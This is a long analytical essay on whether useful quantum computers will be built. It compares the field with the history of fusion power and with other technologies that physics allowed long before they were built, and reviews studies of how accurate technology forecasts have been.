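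Microsoft's claim to have made a topological qubit is disputed. *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026) reports on a critique that the journal Nature published in June 2026. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that the signals in Microsoft's latest paper might be noise. Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh said the paper probably needs to be retracted, as earlier papers associated with the company had been.

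Microsoft stands by its results, and Nature published its reply alongside the critique. The company also points out that DARPA, the US military's research agency, advanced it to the final stage of a programme for evaluating quantum computers after experts examined its published and unpublished data. This is some evidence in Microsoft's favour, but outside physicists cannot check the unpublished data.

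Both sides accept that Majorana modes would protect information if a wire contained them, but they disagree about whether the device does. Real wires have impurities and rough surfaces, which can produce signals similar to those of Majorana modes without giving any protection. Physicists can therefore understand the ideal system very well and still be unsure for years whether they have made it.

The surface code grew out of work by Alexei Kitaev, who also proposed the superconducting wires. Both approaches spread information out so that no local disturbance can reach it. Google had a surface code working below its threshold by 2024, while physicists were still arguing in 2026 about whether Microsoft had a single topological qubit. The theory supported both approaches but didn't indicate which would work first.

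## The comparison with fusion power

Fusion power is the usual example of a technology that physics allows but engineers have not delivered. In *Will We Ever Get Quantum Computers?*, the engineer Jack Ganssle writes that quantum computing "seems a lot like fusion research", because every year brings more claims and uses up more venture capital, but a useful machine gets no noticeably closer. Quantum Zeitgeist raises the same comparison in an article headlined "Will Quantum Computing Turn Out Just Like Nuclear Fusion? Always 50 Years Away?"

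By the 1950s physicists understood the nuclear reactions that a fusion plant would use, and some expected working plants within a few decades, but there are still none. It is therefore reasonable to argue that forecasts in another field could be just as poor, even if its physics is well tested.

### Fusion in stars and bombs

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest reaction to use combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. It releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), about four million times as much energy as burning one atom of carbon. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the helium nucleus 3.5 MeV.

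Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. At the centre of the Sun, where the temperature is about 15 million degrees, a typical nucleus has hundreds of times less energy than it needs to overcome this repulsion. But in quantum mechanics, a particle has a small amplitude for getting through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross, an effect called tunnelling. In 1929 Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans used tunnelling to explain how nuclei in stars could fuse. Fusion is therefore both a success of quantum mechanics and a technology that depends on it.

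In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which showed that people could also cause fusion on a large scale. The remaining problem was to control it and get useful energy out.

### The Lawson condition

At the temperatures needed for fusion, the fuel is a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from their nuclei. In 1955 the engineer John Lawson worked out how well a plasma must hold its heat for a reactor to be useful. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives a modern version of the calculation.

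Suppose each cubic metre of plasma contains *n* nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and the same number of electrons. Each reaction uses one nucleus of each kind, so the number of reactions per second is (*n*/2) × (*n*/2) × *r*, or *n*²*r*/4, where *r* depends on the temperature. The neutrons escape, but magnetic fields can hold the charged helium nuclei, which then heat the plasma. If each helium nucleus has energy *E*, the heating power is *n*²*rE*/4.

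The plasma also loses heat. Physicists measure its temperature *T* in thousands of electronvolts (keV), with 1 keV equal to about 12 million degrees. Each nucleus and each electron has an average energy of 3*T*/2, so a cubic metre holds 3*nT* of heat. The *energy confinement time*, τ, is the time in which that much heat leaks out, so the rate of loss is 3*nT*/τ. The plasma stays hot by itself if the heating is at least as large as the loss:

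*n*²*rE*/4 ≥ 3*nT*/τ

Multiplying both sides by 4*T*τ/(*nrE*) gives:

*nT*τ ≥ 12*T*²/(*rE*)

Between about 10 and 20 keV, *r* increases roughly as the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side hardly changes. The left-hand side, the density times the temperature times the confinement time, is called the *triple product*. A plasma that meets the condition needs no outside heating, which is one meaning of *ignition*.

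Wurzel and Hsu find that ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, allowing for the energy that the plasma radiates as X-rays. This minimum is for a pure, uniform plasma at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. To ignite at that temperature, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 1/250,000 of the number of molecules in the same volume of air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

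A denser plasma needs a shorter confinement time. A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma in a ring-shaped chamber, and its confinement time is typically less than a second. A laser facility instead crushes a small capsule of fuel to a very high density for about a ten-billionth of a second.

The *gain* of an experiment is the fusion energy it releases divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven, and reaching it in an ideal plasma takes a triple product of about 4.6 × 10²⁰. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a power plant would probably need a gain of at least about 20 with magnetic fusion or 100 with laser fusion. If a laser turned 10% of its electricity into light and the plant turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, a gain of 25 would produce just enough electricity to run the laser. With a gain of 100, the laser would still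 use a quarter of the plant's output.

### Forecasts and budgets

At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within twenty years. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) includes later forecasts by US officials and Congress.

| Year of forecast | Goal | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Show that fusion power is scientifically feasible | 1977–78 |
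| 1971 | The same, with adequate funding | 1980 |
| 1974 | Demonstration power plant | Late 1990s |
| 1976 | Demonstration power plant | 2005–2010 |
| 1980 | Demonstration power plant, in an act of Congress | 2000 |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 40 to 50 years away |
| 1990 | Commercial fusion power | 2025 |

The physicist Peter Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that when fusion programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and after 20 years it was 20 years away. By 2022 he thought a commercial reactor could be more than 50 years away. Turchi's pattern would put a useful quantum computer in about 2058, if the field's age is counted from Shor's algorithm in 1994. But the pattern depends only on a field's age, and Turchi points out that people once told the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

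The forecasts look better when their conditions are included. In *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), ERDA, the agency then in charge of US energy research, set out five possible programmes, called Logics, each with its own level of funding.

| Programme | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Not given |
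| Logic II: moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower programme would have cost less per year, and Congress sets budgets by the year. It would not have saved money overall, because it would have had to pay staff and run laboratories for more years.

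Rowberg's figures for congressional funding from 1978 to 1998 add up to about $11.1 billion in 2000 dollars, or $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which is 29% of the cost of Logic III. Spending slightly exceeded the Logic II budget for the first two years but soon fell far below it. In 1988 Logic III called for $879 million, and Congress provided the equivalent of about $190 million. The 1980 act set 2000 as the target date for a demonstration plant, but Congress never appropriated the money to meet it.

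The 1976 planners gave 1998 as the date for a plant, assuming a budget that the programme did not get, so it is unfair to say that they wrongly promised one. Nobody knows whether the full budget would have been enough.

There are good reasons to doubt it. The United States did build the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), the next big machine in the 1976 plan. Congress expected it to reach breakeven, a gain of 1, but its highest gain was 0.28. Europe paid for a larger tokamak, the Joint European Torus (JET), which also fell short of breakeven. In the 1976 plan's pessimistic case for Logic III, the physics results were worse than expected, but the demonstration plant was delayed only to 2005. The planners seem to have allowed too little for surprises in both the physics and the budget.

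The forecasts also affected the budget. In the early 1970s, Congress increased fusion funding after officials said they might show feasibility by 1980. When the Department of Energy later said practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, a congressional committee expressed concern. Rowberg thinks the realisation that fusion would take decades was a turning point, after which support for the budget declined. Officials could expect more money if they gave shorter estimates, which is a reason to distrust forecasts from people who need funding.

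### Progress towards ignition

Ganssle's complaint that the field never seems to get closer is wrong about fusion. The table uses measurements that Wurzel and Hsu (2025) collected in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Compared with the ideal minimum for ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 3 million times too low |
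| 1969 | T-3 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 times too low |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 times too low |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 times too low |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 times too low |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 times too low |
| 2039, planned | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 2.6 times the minimum |

The record triple product doubled about every 1.7 years between 1969 and 1995. No tokamak had beaten the 1995 figure by the time of the 2025 paper. The triple product is only a rough guide to performance, since TFTR set its record partly by reaching an unusually high temperature, and the gain in that experiment was just 0.16.

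JET holds the tokamak record for gain, just over 0.6, which it set in 1997 by producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating. Later experiments released more total energy, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. Their gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, because the team was aiming for longer operation and testing methods for a future reactor.

Laser fusion reached breakeven first, but needed far more energy than its inventor, John Nuckolls, had expected. At a June event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalled that Nuckolls had originally predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The laboratory eventually needed two million joules. Nuckolls had based his estimate on hand calculations and simple one-dimensional computer models.

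Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the National Ignition Facility (NIF), whose 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can. The walls give off X-rays, which burn off the outside of a capsule of fuel and drive the rest inwards. The laboratory had hoped for ignition by 2012, but in November 2013 a shot with 1.9 million joules of laser light released only 17,000 joules of fusion energy. In August 2021 about the same amount of light released 1.3 million joules. The large increase is typical of crossing a threshold. Once the helium nuclei produced by fusion heat the fuel faster than it cools, each reaction helps to cause more.

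On 5 December 2022, NIF released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to exceed breakeven, the point at which the fusion energy released equals the energy of the laser light reaching the target. This definition excludes the electricity used by the laser, which was about 300 megajoules, roughly a hundred times the fusion energy released.

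### Fusion in late 2026

NIF's best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of just over 4. That output was only about 3% of the electricity the laser uses. The news site OKDIARIO reports that NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Gordon Brunton (2026), said that debris had damaged the optics, so the laboratory had limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules while it made repairs. It plans to upgrade the laser to 2.6 megajoules and release more than 30 megajoules per shot from 2032. That would be a gain of about 12, far below the 100 that a power plant would probably need. A plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

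The largest magnetic fusion project is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, which aims for a gain of 10. Governments were discussing it by 1986, and it should start using deuterium and tritium in 2039, 53 years later. SPARC, a smaller tokamak that the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, aims for a gain of at least 2. In their 2025 paper, Wurzel and Hsu gave 2027 as its date and noted that the schedules for both machines had slipped since their earlier study.

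Private companies are more optimistic. About 70% of fusion firms still expect the private sector to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026). But some are still far from reactor temperatures. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion said it had heated plasma to more than 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That is about a fourteenth of the best temperature for a deuterium–tritium reactor.

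In August, the journalist Darrell Proctor (2026) reported in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* that another company, Fuse, had announced a record for private firms of 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot. Even if every neutron came from the deuterium–tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules, which is less than one two-millionth of NIF's record. Pacific Fusion is at an earlier stage. It broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico the same month, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

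### The five premises applied to fusion

The argument for quantum computers in five premises has a fairly close parallel in fusion.

| Premise | Fusion power | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The theory is accurate where tested | Yes | Yes |
| 2. It holds in the conditions the machine needs | Yes, as stars and hydrogen bombs show | No failure seen up to about 100 qubits, but the tests are loose |
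| 3. The machine works if certain conditions hold | Lawson's condition | The threshold theorem |
| 4. Real devices can meet those conditions | NIF has ignited fuel, but no tokamak has | Small codes work, but nobody has tested long computations |
| 5. People can build it at a bearable cost by a stated date | Not so far, and many forecasts have failed | Unknown |

Premise 2 was never in doubt for fusion. Nobody concluded from decades of delay that nuclear physics was wrong, and NIF eventually showed that controlled ignition was possible. The history of fusion therefore doesn't support Levin's and 't Hooft's doubts that quantum mechanics holds for large entangled states. It also provides little evidence against those doubts, because stars had already shown that fusion works, whereas there is no known natural example of a long, error-corrected quantum computation.

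The history of fusion is a much better warning about premise 5. Physicists were right that fusion could release large amounts of energy, but they badly underestimated the time and equipment needed to control it.

The comparison also gives a mild reason for caution about premise 4. Nuckolls's estimate was 2,000 times too low because the fuel behaved in ways that his simple models left out. This behaviour followed from known laws, but nobody could calculate it at the time. Large quantum processors could likewise have correlated noise that no one has predicted, even if quantum mechanics is correct.

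### Why quantum computers may be more predictable

In a tokamak, turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, much as currents carry heat through boiling water. For decades physicists could not calculate this loss accurately from basic laws. They measured confinement times in existing machines, fitted formulas to the results and used these *scaling laws* to predict how the next machine would perform. Under the 1976 plan, tests of how confinement changes with size, current, density and temperature were to continue until a full-scale prototype was running.

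In 1982 physicists discovered that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds heat much better once it receives enough heating power. But according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), they could not reliably predict how much power this takes until a Swiss group published a new model in 2026. ITER's designers expect a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, more than five times the longest time Wurzel and Hsu list for an existing tokamak.

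Lawson's condition doesn't remove this difficulty, because it takes the confinement time as given. Engineers can estimate that time from smaller machines, but they can't measure it until they have built the full-sized one. The threshold theorem, which has no counterpart in fusion, is more useful for planning because it starts from error rates that experimenters can measure on small processors.

This advantage depends on errors staying weakly correlated as the machine grows. Google's processors have already had some unexpected errors, but these were small surprises compared with the difference between 1,000 joules and two million.

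The estimated requirements for the two technologies have also moved in opposite directions. The laser energy needed for ignition turned out to be 2,000 times higher than first predicted, because Nuckolls started from an idealised model and experiments revealed further losses. Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA fell about 1,000-fold between 2012 and 2025, as designers replaced inefficient circuits and codes with better ones.

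This is encouraging for quantum computing, but the qubit estimates are less well tested than NIF's figure, which comes from a machine that worked. They still assume hardware that nobody has built, and they could rise again if large machines turn out to be noisier than small ones.

Quantum engineers can also learn from their mistakes faster than fusion engineers can. Turchi thinks electric rockets succeeded partly because engineers could quickly build and test one version after another, and that fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for this. A quantum processor is much smaller than a tokamak, and Google reduced the damage from radiation impacts just by redesigning its chip. A tokamak team with a similar problem might have to wait decades for the next machine.

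Fusion also faces a harder commercial test because it would produce electricity, which people can already buy from other sources. A reliable fusion plant could still fail because its power cost too much. Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and public acceptance as equal in importance to energy gain. A quantum computer could do things that no ordinary computer can, so a billion-dollar machine might be worth building for one important task. But this advantage could shrink as encryption changes and ordinary computers get better at simulation.

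### What the two fields share

Both technologies have a large minimum size. Fusion produces heat throughout a plasma's volume, but the heat escapes through the surface. A larger plasma is easier to keep hot because it has less surface for its volume and heat from the centre has further to travel. A small tokamak therefore can't work as a low-output power plant. Quantum computers have a similar minimum, since even the smallest codebreaking designs need more than 10,000 physical qubits. Developers in both fields therefore have to spend a great deal before they can sell their main product.

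This makes it risky to extrapolate from past progress. The triple product in tokamaks rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, and someone extrapolating in 1995 might reasonably have expected ignition within about five years. But the next step needed a much larger machine, and several governments had to agree to pay for it. Quantum hardware has improved quickly during a period when each new processor was fairly small. Progress could slow in the same way if the next step is a million-qubit machine that costs billions of dollars. The designs with tens of thousands of atoms matter partly because they might avoid that step.

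Both fields also require a lot of engineering after the basic demonstration. The 1976 fusion plan divided the work into 21 areas, only four of which were mainly physics. The others included materials, tritium handling, maintenance and safety. Rowberg expected the engineering problems to be about as hard as proving the science. Builders of quantum computers still have to combine parts they have only demonstrated separately.

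Finally, both fields raise money partly by promising results. Opinions Libres' *Sorting out the confusion on quantum computing utility* (2025) says that the heads of Nvidia and Meta expected useful quantum computers to be decades away, while the heads of Microsoft and Google said they were years away. Microsoft and Google are both building quantum computers, so their optimism could reflect inside knowledge, a need to justify the spending, or both. Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* reports that investors also promise large benefits for artificial intelligence, but that experts doubt these claims.

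The 1976 fusion plan included a budget for each date and the expected result if the money did not come, so we can see which assumption failed. A promise of a quantum computer by 2030 is hard to judge unless it also includes how much the machine will cost, who will pay for it and which parts nobody has yet demonstrated.

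## Other technologies that were possible long before they were built

A forecaster who compared quantum computers with a technology other than fusion would reach a different answer. Physicists built the first nuclear reactor less than four years after the discovery of fission, but took a century to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. IBM worked on a superconducting computer for almost two decades and then gave up, even though the underlying physics was sound, as it was in the other two cases.

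### Forecasting from similar cases

People planning a project usually estimate how long it will take by adding up the time for each step. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the *inside view*. They argued that it produces overly optimistic forecasts because planners treat their project as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones. The *outside view* starts from those statistics.

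In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes being on a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years. When he asked a colleague how similar teams had done, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke, but thinks the outside view generally gives the right range "if the reference class is properly chosen".

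The planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The planner collects comparable past projects, works out how far they overran, and adjusts the new plan to match. For example, if eight out of ten past railway lines cost at most 50% more than their budgets, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 50% to the initial estimate.

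Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar past projects. A planned railway can be compared with many earlier railways, but there are no earlier large quantum computers. A quantum computer is also a computer, a precision instrument, a big physics project and a commercial product, and each description suggests a different set of past cases. Even for ordinary large projects, *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, identifies open questions about the method's validity and limits.

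### Flight and the nuclear reactor

One of the thirteen reasons Aaronson listed in 2006 is historical. He imagined someone asking why nobody had built a quantum computer after ten years of trying, and answered that since the 1600s "science has often been generations ahead of technology". His first example is Samuel Johnson's *Rasselas*, written in 1759, in which a character correctly explains why a heavier-than-air flying machine should be possible, but falls into a lake when he tries to fly the one he built. The Wright brothers flew 144 years after the book was written.

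Historians often trace the modern aeroplane to 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley drew a craft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. Birds had already shown that flight was possible, but the theory of wings was poor. One formula, based on Newton's model of air, underestimated the lift at small angles by a factor of more than ten. The Wrights found the published figures unreliable, so in 1901 they tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

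Steam engines were too heavy for the power they gave. The Wrights used a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower that weighed roughly 80 kilograms. They also needed the skill they had gained from years of learning to control gliders. Samuel Langley lacked that experience, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded, even though he had government money and an engine four times as powerful.

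The nuclear reactor took much less time. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those neutrons could set off the same reaction in other atoms, but he didn't know of an element that would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and other physicists soon showed that it releases more neutrons when it splits. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. That was nine years after Szilard's idea and just under four years after the discovery of fission.

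Fermi's reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron in such a pile leads to an average of *k* new ones, so after *n* generations one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.9, about one neutron is left after 100 generations for every 38,000 at the start, while if *k* is 1.1, each starting neutron has become almost 14,000. Impurities in the graphite absorb neutrons and lower *k*. A pile also loses neutrons through its surface, but a larger pile loses a smaller share of them.

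The group built a series of small piles and used each to calculate *k* for an infinitely large pile. An early result was 0.87, so no pile of that material would have worked at any size. Purer materials and a better arrangement raised the figure above 1 by the summer of 1942, and after that the group mainly needed to build a big enough pile. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Kuperberg compared quantum computing to this project. He wrote that it was not obvious at first that people could make a reactor work, but that well before the end it was clear whether a particular attempt would succeed.

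The comparison is good because error correction also has a threshold that engineers can test on small devices. But the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut itself down within about a day of starting in September 1944. Xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons, an effect that had been too weak to notice in the small Chicago pile. The reactor recovered only because cautious engineers had built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. A large quantum computer could similarly run into a new source of noise, and it might or might not have enough spare capacity to recover.

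### Gravitational waves

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and the following year predicted gravitational waves, which stretch space very slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another. The theory's equations were right, but physicists disagreed for decades about whether they implied that the waves were real. Einstein himself briefly decided in 1936 that they were not.

Even a strong gravitational wave changes lengths by only about one part in 10²¹. The LIGO detectors compare the lengths of two arms, each four kilometres long, so they have to measure a change of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Ground vibrations, the heat of the mirrors and random variations in the laser light all cause larger disturbances unless engineers suppress them.

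In 1972 Rainer Weiss of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a laser detector for gravitational waves and estimated the size of each source of noise. LIGO searched from 2002 to 2010 without finding a wave. The team then rebuilt the detectors with better mirrors, a stronger laser and more isolation from the ground, and recorded the first wave on 14 September 2015. The detection came 99 years after Einstein predicted the waves and 43 years after Weiss's analysis, and the project had cost about a billion dollars by then.

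Of the six cases, LIGO is the closest to quantum computing in the daily work it required. The team listed the sources of noise and reduced them one at a time. They could also reject a disturbance that appeared in only one of LIGO's two detectors, which are 3,000 kilometres apart. A quantum computer lacks this advantage, and its errors have to be found and corrected inside the machine before they spoil the calculation.

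### Babbage's computer and extreme-ultraviolet light

Aaronson's other example is Charles Babbage, who in 1834 began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would read its instructions from punched cards. The design did not conflict with any fundamental theory, and Aaronson calls it a century ahead of its time. Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941.

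Babbage had already failed to finish a simpler machine for printing mathematical tables, on which the British government spent about £17,000. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of a later design of it, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make, and it worked. So the main difficulty was probably paying for and organising the production of thousands of matching parts. The Analytical Engine would have been much larger, and nobody has built a complete one.

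When computers were finally built, they used electrical relays and then electronic valves, so a forecast based on the price and precision of brass gears would have tracked the wrong component. Forecasts of quantum computers based on today's superconducting chips or trapped ions carry a similar risk.

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. In 1986 the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with light now called extreme ultraviolet. The industry later settled on a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres it used before.

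The optics were well understood, but air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After about eleven reflections, including one from the patterned mask, about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. The light source therefore has to be very bright, and early ones were far too weak for a factory. The design that worked fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

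Chips made this way went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's images and more than a decade later than the industry had planned. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept using the older light by printing a single layer in several steps. This made the new technology less urgent, but each extra step raised the old method's cost. In 2012, three of the largest chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, were worried enough about future costs to help pay for the new machines.

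### IBM's superconducting computer

In 1962 Brian Josephson used quantum mechanics to predict that pairs of electrons would pass without resistance through a thin barrier between two superconductors. Experimenters soon confirmed this. Such a device, called a Josephson junction, can switch very quickly between zero voltage and a small voltage, so it can represent 0 and 1 in an ordinary computer. Google and IBM now build the qubits in their quantum computers from the same component.

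IBM began work on Josephson junctions in 1964, and two years later Juri Matisoo showed that one could switch in less than a billionth of a second. The US National Security Agency agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the project's cost, because it hoped for a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes. By the early 1980s the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) tells its history.

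In 1980 IBM asked a committee to compare Josephson technology with silicon over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. That lead was small, given that silicon kept improving. If the speed of silicon doubled every three years, for example, a threefold lead would disappear in less than five years and a sixfold lead in less than eight.

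Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project. One of the other three, the engineer Joseph Logue, thought it had been so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault. IBM put him in charge and gave him two years. A second comparison then found that Josephson chips looked less likely to work and less competitive even if they did, and IBM stopped the project on 23 September 1983. The project had cost about $250 million in 2016 dollars.

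Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, says IBM's two main reasons were the rapid progress of silicon and the difficulty of designing a fast memory. He also explains why the computer could not run nearly as fast as its gates could switch. Once a junction has switched, it stays switched until the current stops, so the power supply has to reset every gate in each cycle. The chance that a gate fails to reset rises exponentially as the cycles get shorter. To make such failures rare enough, the supply had to take more than 600 trillionths of a second to change over, while the fastest gate at the time could switch in 4.2 trillionths.

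None of this made the computer impossible. Hayakawa's laboratory in Japan built a circuit of 650 gates that multiplied two four-bit numbers in a billionth of a second. Tech Monitor later reported that the same laboratory claimed to have built a complete four-chip computer that ran a billion instructions a second on very little power. The Japanese programme still ended in 1989 with the same conclusion as IBM's. A US government assessment published by NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, found no significant research problems left in a newer kind of superconducting logic, but nearly all computers still use silicon.

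Hardly anyone at IBM could have predicted the result from the physics. Mody found that the company's best-known sceptics, Landauer and Robert Keyes, were open to persuasion at the time. In 1975 Keyes called superconducting devices the most likely route to a much faster computer. Ten years later he wrote that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

### Correct theory, different outcomes

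| Technology | Date of the idea | State of the theory | What was missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799 | Newton's laws allowed it, but nobody could calculate lift well | A light engine and a method of control | Worked in 1903, after 104 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | Clear once physicists discovered fission in 1938 | The right element, then pure materials | Worked in 1942, after 9 years |
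| Detecting gravitational waves | 1916 | Correct, though physicists argued about it for decades | Control of noise | Worked in 2015, after 99 years |
| Programmable computer | 1834 | No known obstacle | Affordable manufacturing, and later a better component | Worked in 1941, after 107 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking | 1986 | Well understood | A bright light source and precise mirrors | On sale in 2019, after 33 years |
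| IBM's Josephson computer | 1964 | Well understood and confirmed | A fast memory and a lasting lead over silicon | Abandoned in 1983, after 19 years |

The theory behind IBM's project was at least as good as the theory behind the five successes. Josephson's prediction followed directly from quantum mechanics and has passed extremely precise tests, whereas the Wrights worked without a reliable theory of wings.

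Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the old odds that a project will succeed by the probability of seeing the evidence if the project will succeed, and divides by the probability of seeing it if the project will fail. Among projects that physics allows, correct theory is present whether they succeed or fail, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. Correct theory is still very useful for ruling out machines such as perpetual-motion engines. The introduction to Harrow's first post in his debate with Kalai credits Cristopher Moore with suggesting that quantum computers resemble flying machines more than perpetual motion. If Moore is right, quantum computers are among the machines that physics allows, but those include the Josephson computer as well as the aeroplane.

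### How long new technologies take

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied 13 technologies, mostly in energy and consumer electronics. They measured the time from each technology's first laboratory test until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years. The flat-screen LCD television was the quickest, at 20 years, and the car was the slowest, at 69. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other nine technologies.

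*Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) found a longer average, at least 50 years, for 29 radical innovations. This is probably in part because it counted from the first concept instead of the first laboratory test. The choice of starting point can change the figure by decades. For example, Gross and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell of 1954, although physicists had demonstrated the same effect in selenium in the 1870s.

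For quantum computing, the first method might start in 1995, when physicists in Colorado demonstrated a quantum logic gate on a trapped ion. Adding 32 years gives 2027, but the range of 20 to 69 years gives 2015 to 2064. The second method might start with Feynman's proposal in 1981 and give 2031. Both studies measure the time to widespread use, but even one codebreaking machine would matter.

Golder and colleagues found that 76% of the firms that were first to commercialise an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. Quantum computing could therefore eventually succeed even if today's leading companies do not.

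### How often long-range forecasts come true

Researchers have also gone back to old forecasts and checked them. Their results appear to disagree badly.

| Study | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* | American predictions about technology and its effects | Less than half |
| Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* | 100 innovations that a 1967 book expected by 2000 | Less than half overall, but about 80% in computing and communications |
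| Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* | Technology forecasts over various periods | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, and 14% beyond that |
| Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* | 128 technology forecasts at least ten years ahead | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* | 81 forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

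Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring. In the studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues, a forecast counted as correct only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, the margin is seven and a half years, so a technology that arrived in 2005 would count as a failure. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, because they asked only whether a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' own caveats, such as that a technology would appear if research went well.

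Kott and Perconti's forecasts scored 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright saw a similar difference and suggested that it arose because computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and better by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Quantum computers also process information, but that doesn't make them easy to forecast, because their record of improvement is much shorter and the remaining problems are mostly physical ones, such as wiring, lasers and cooling.

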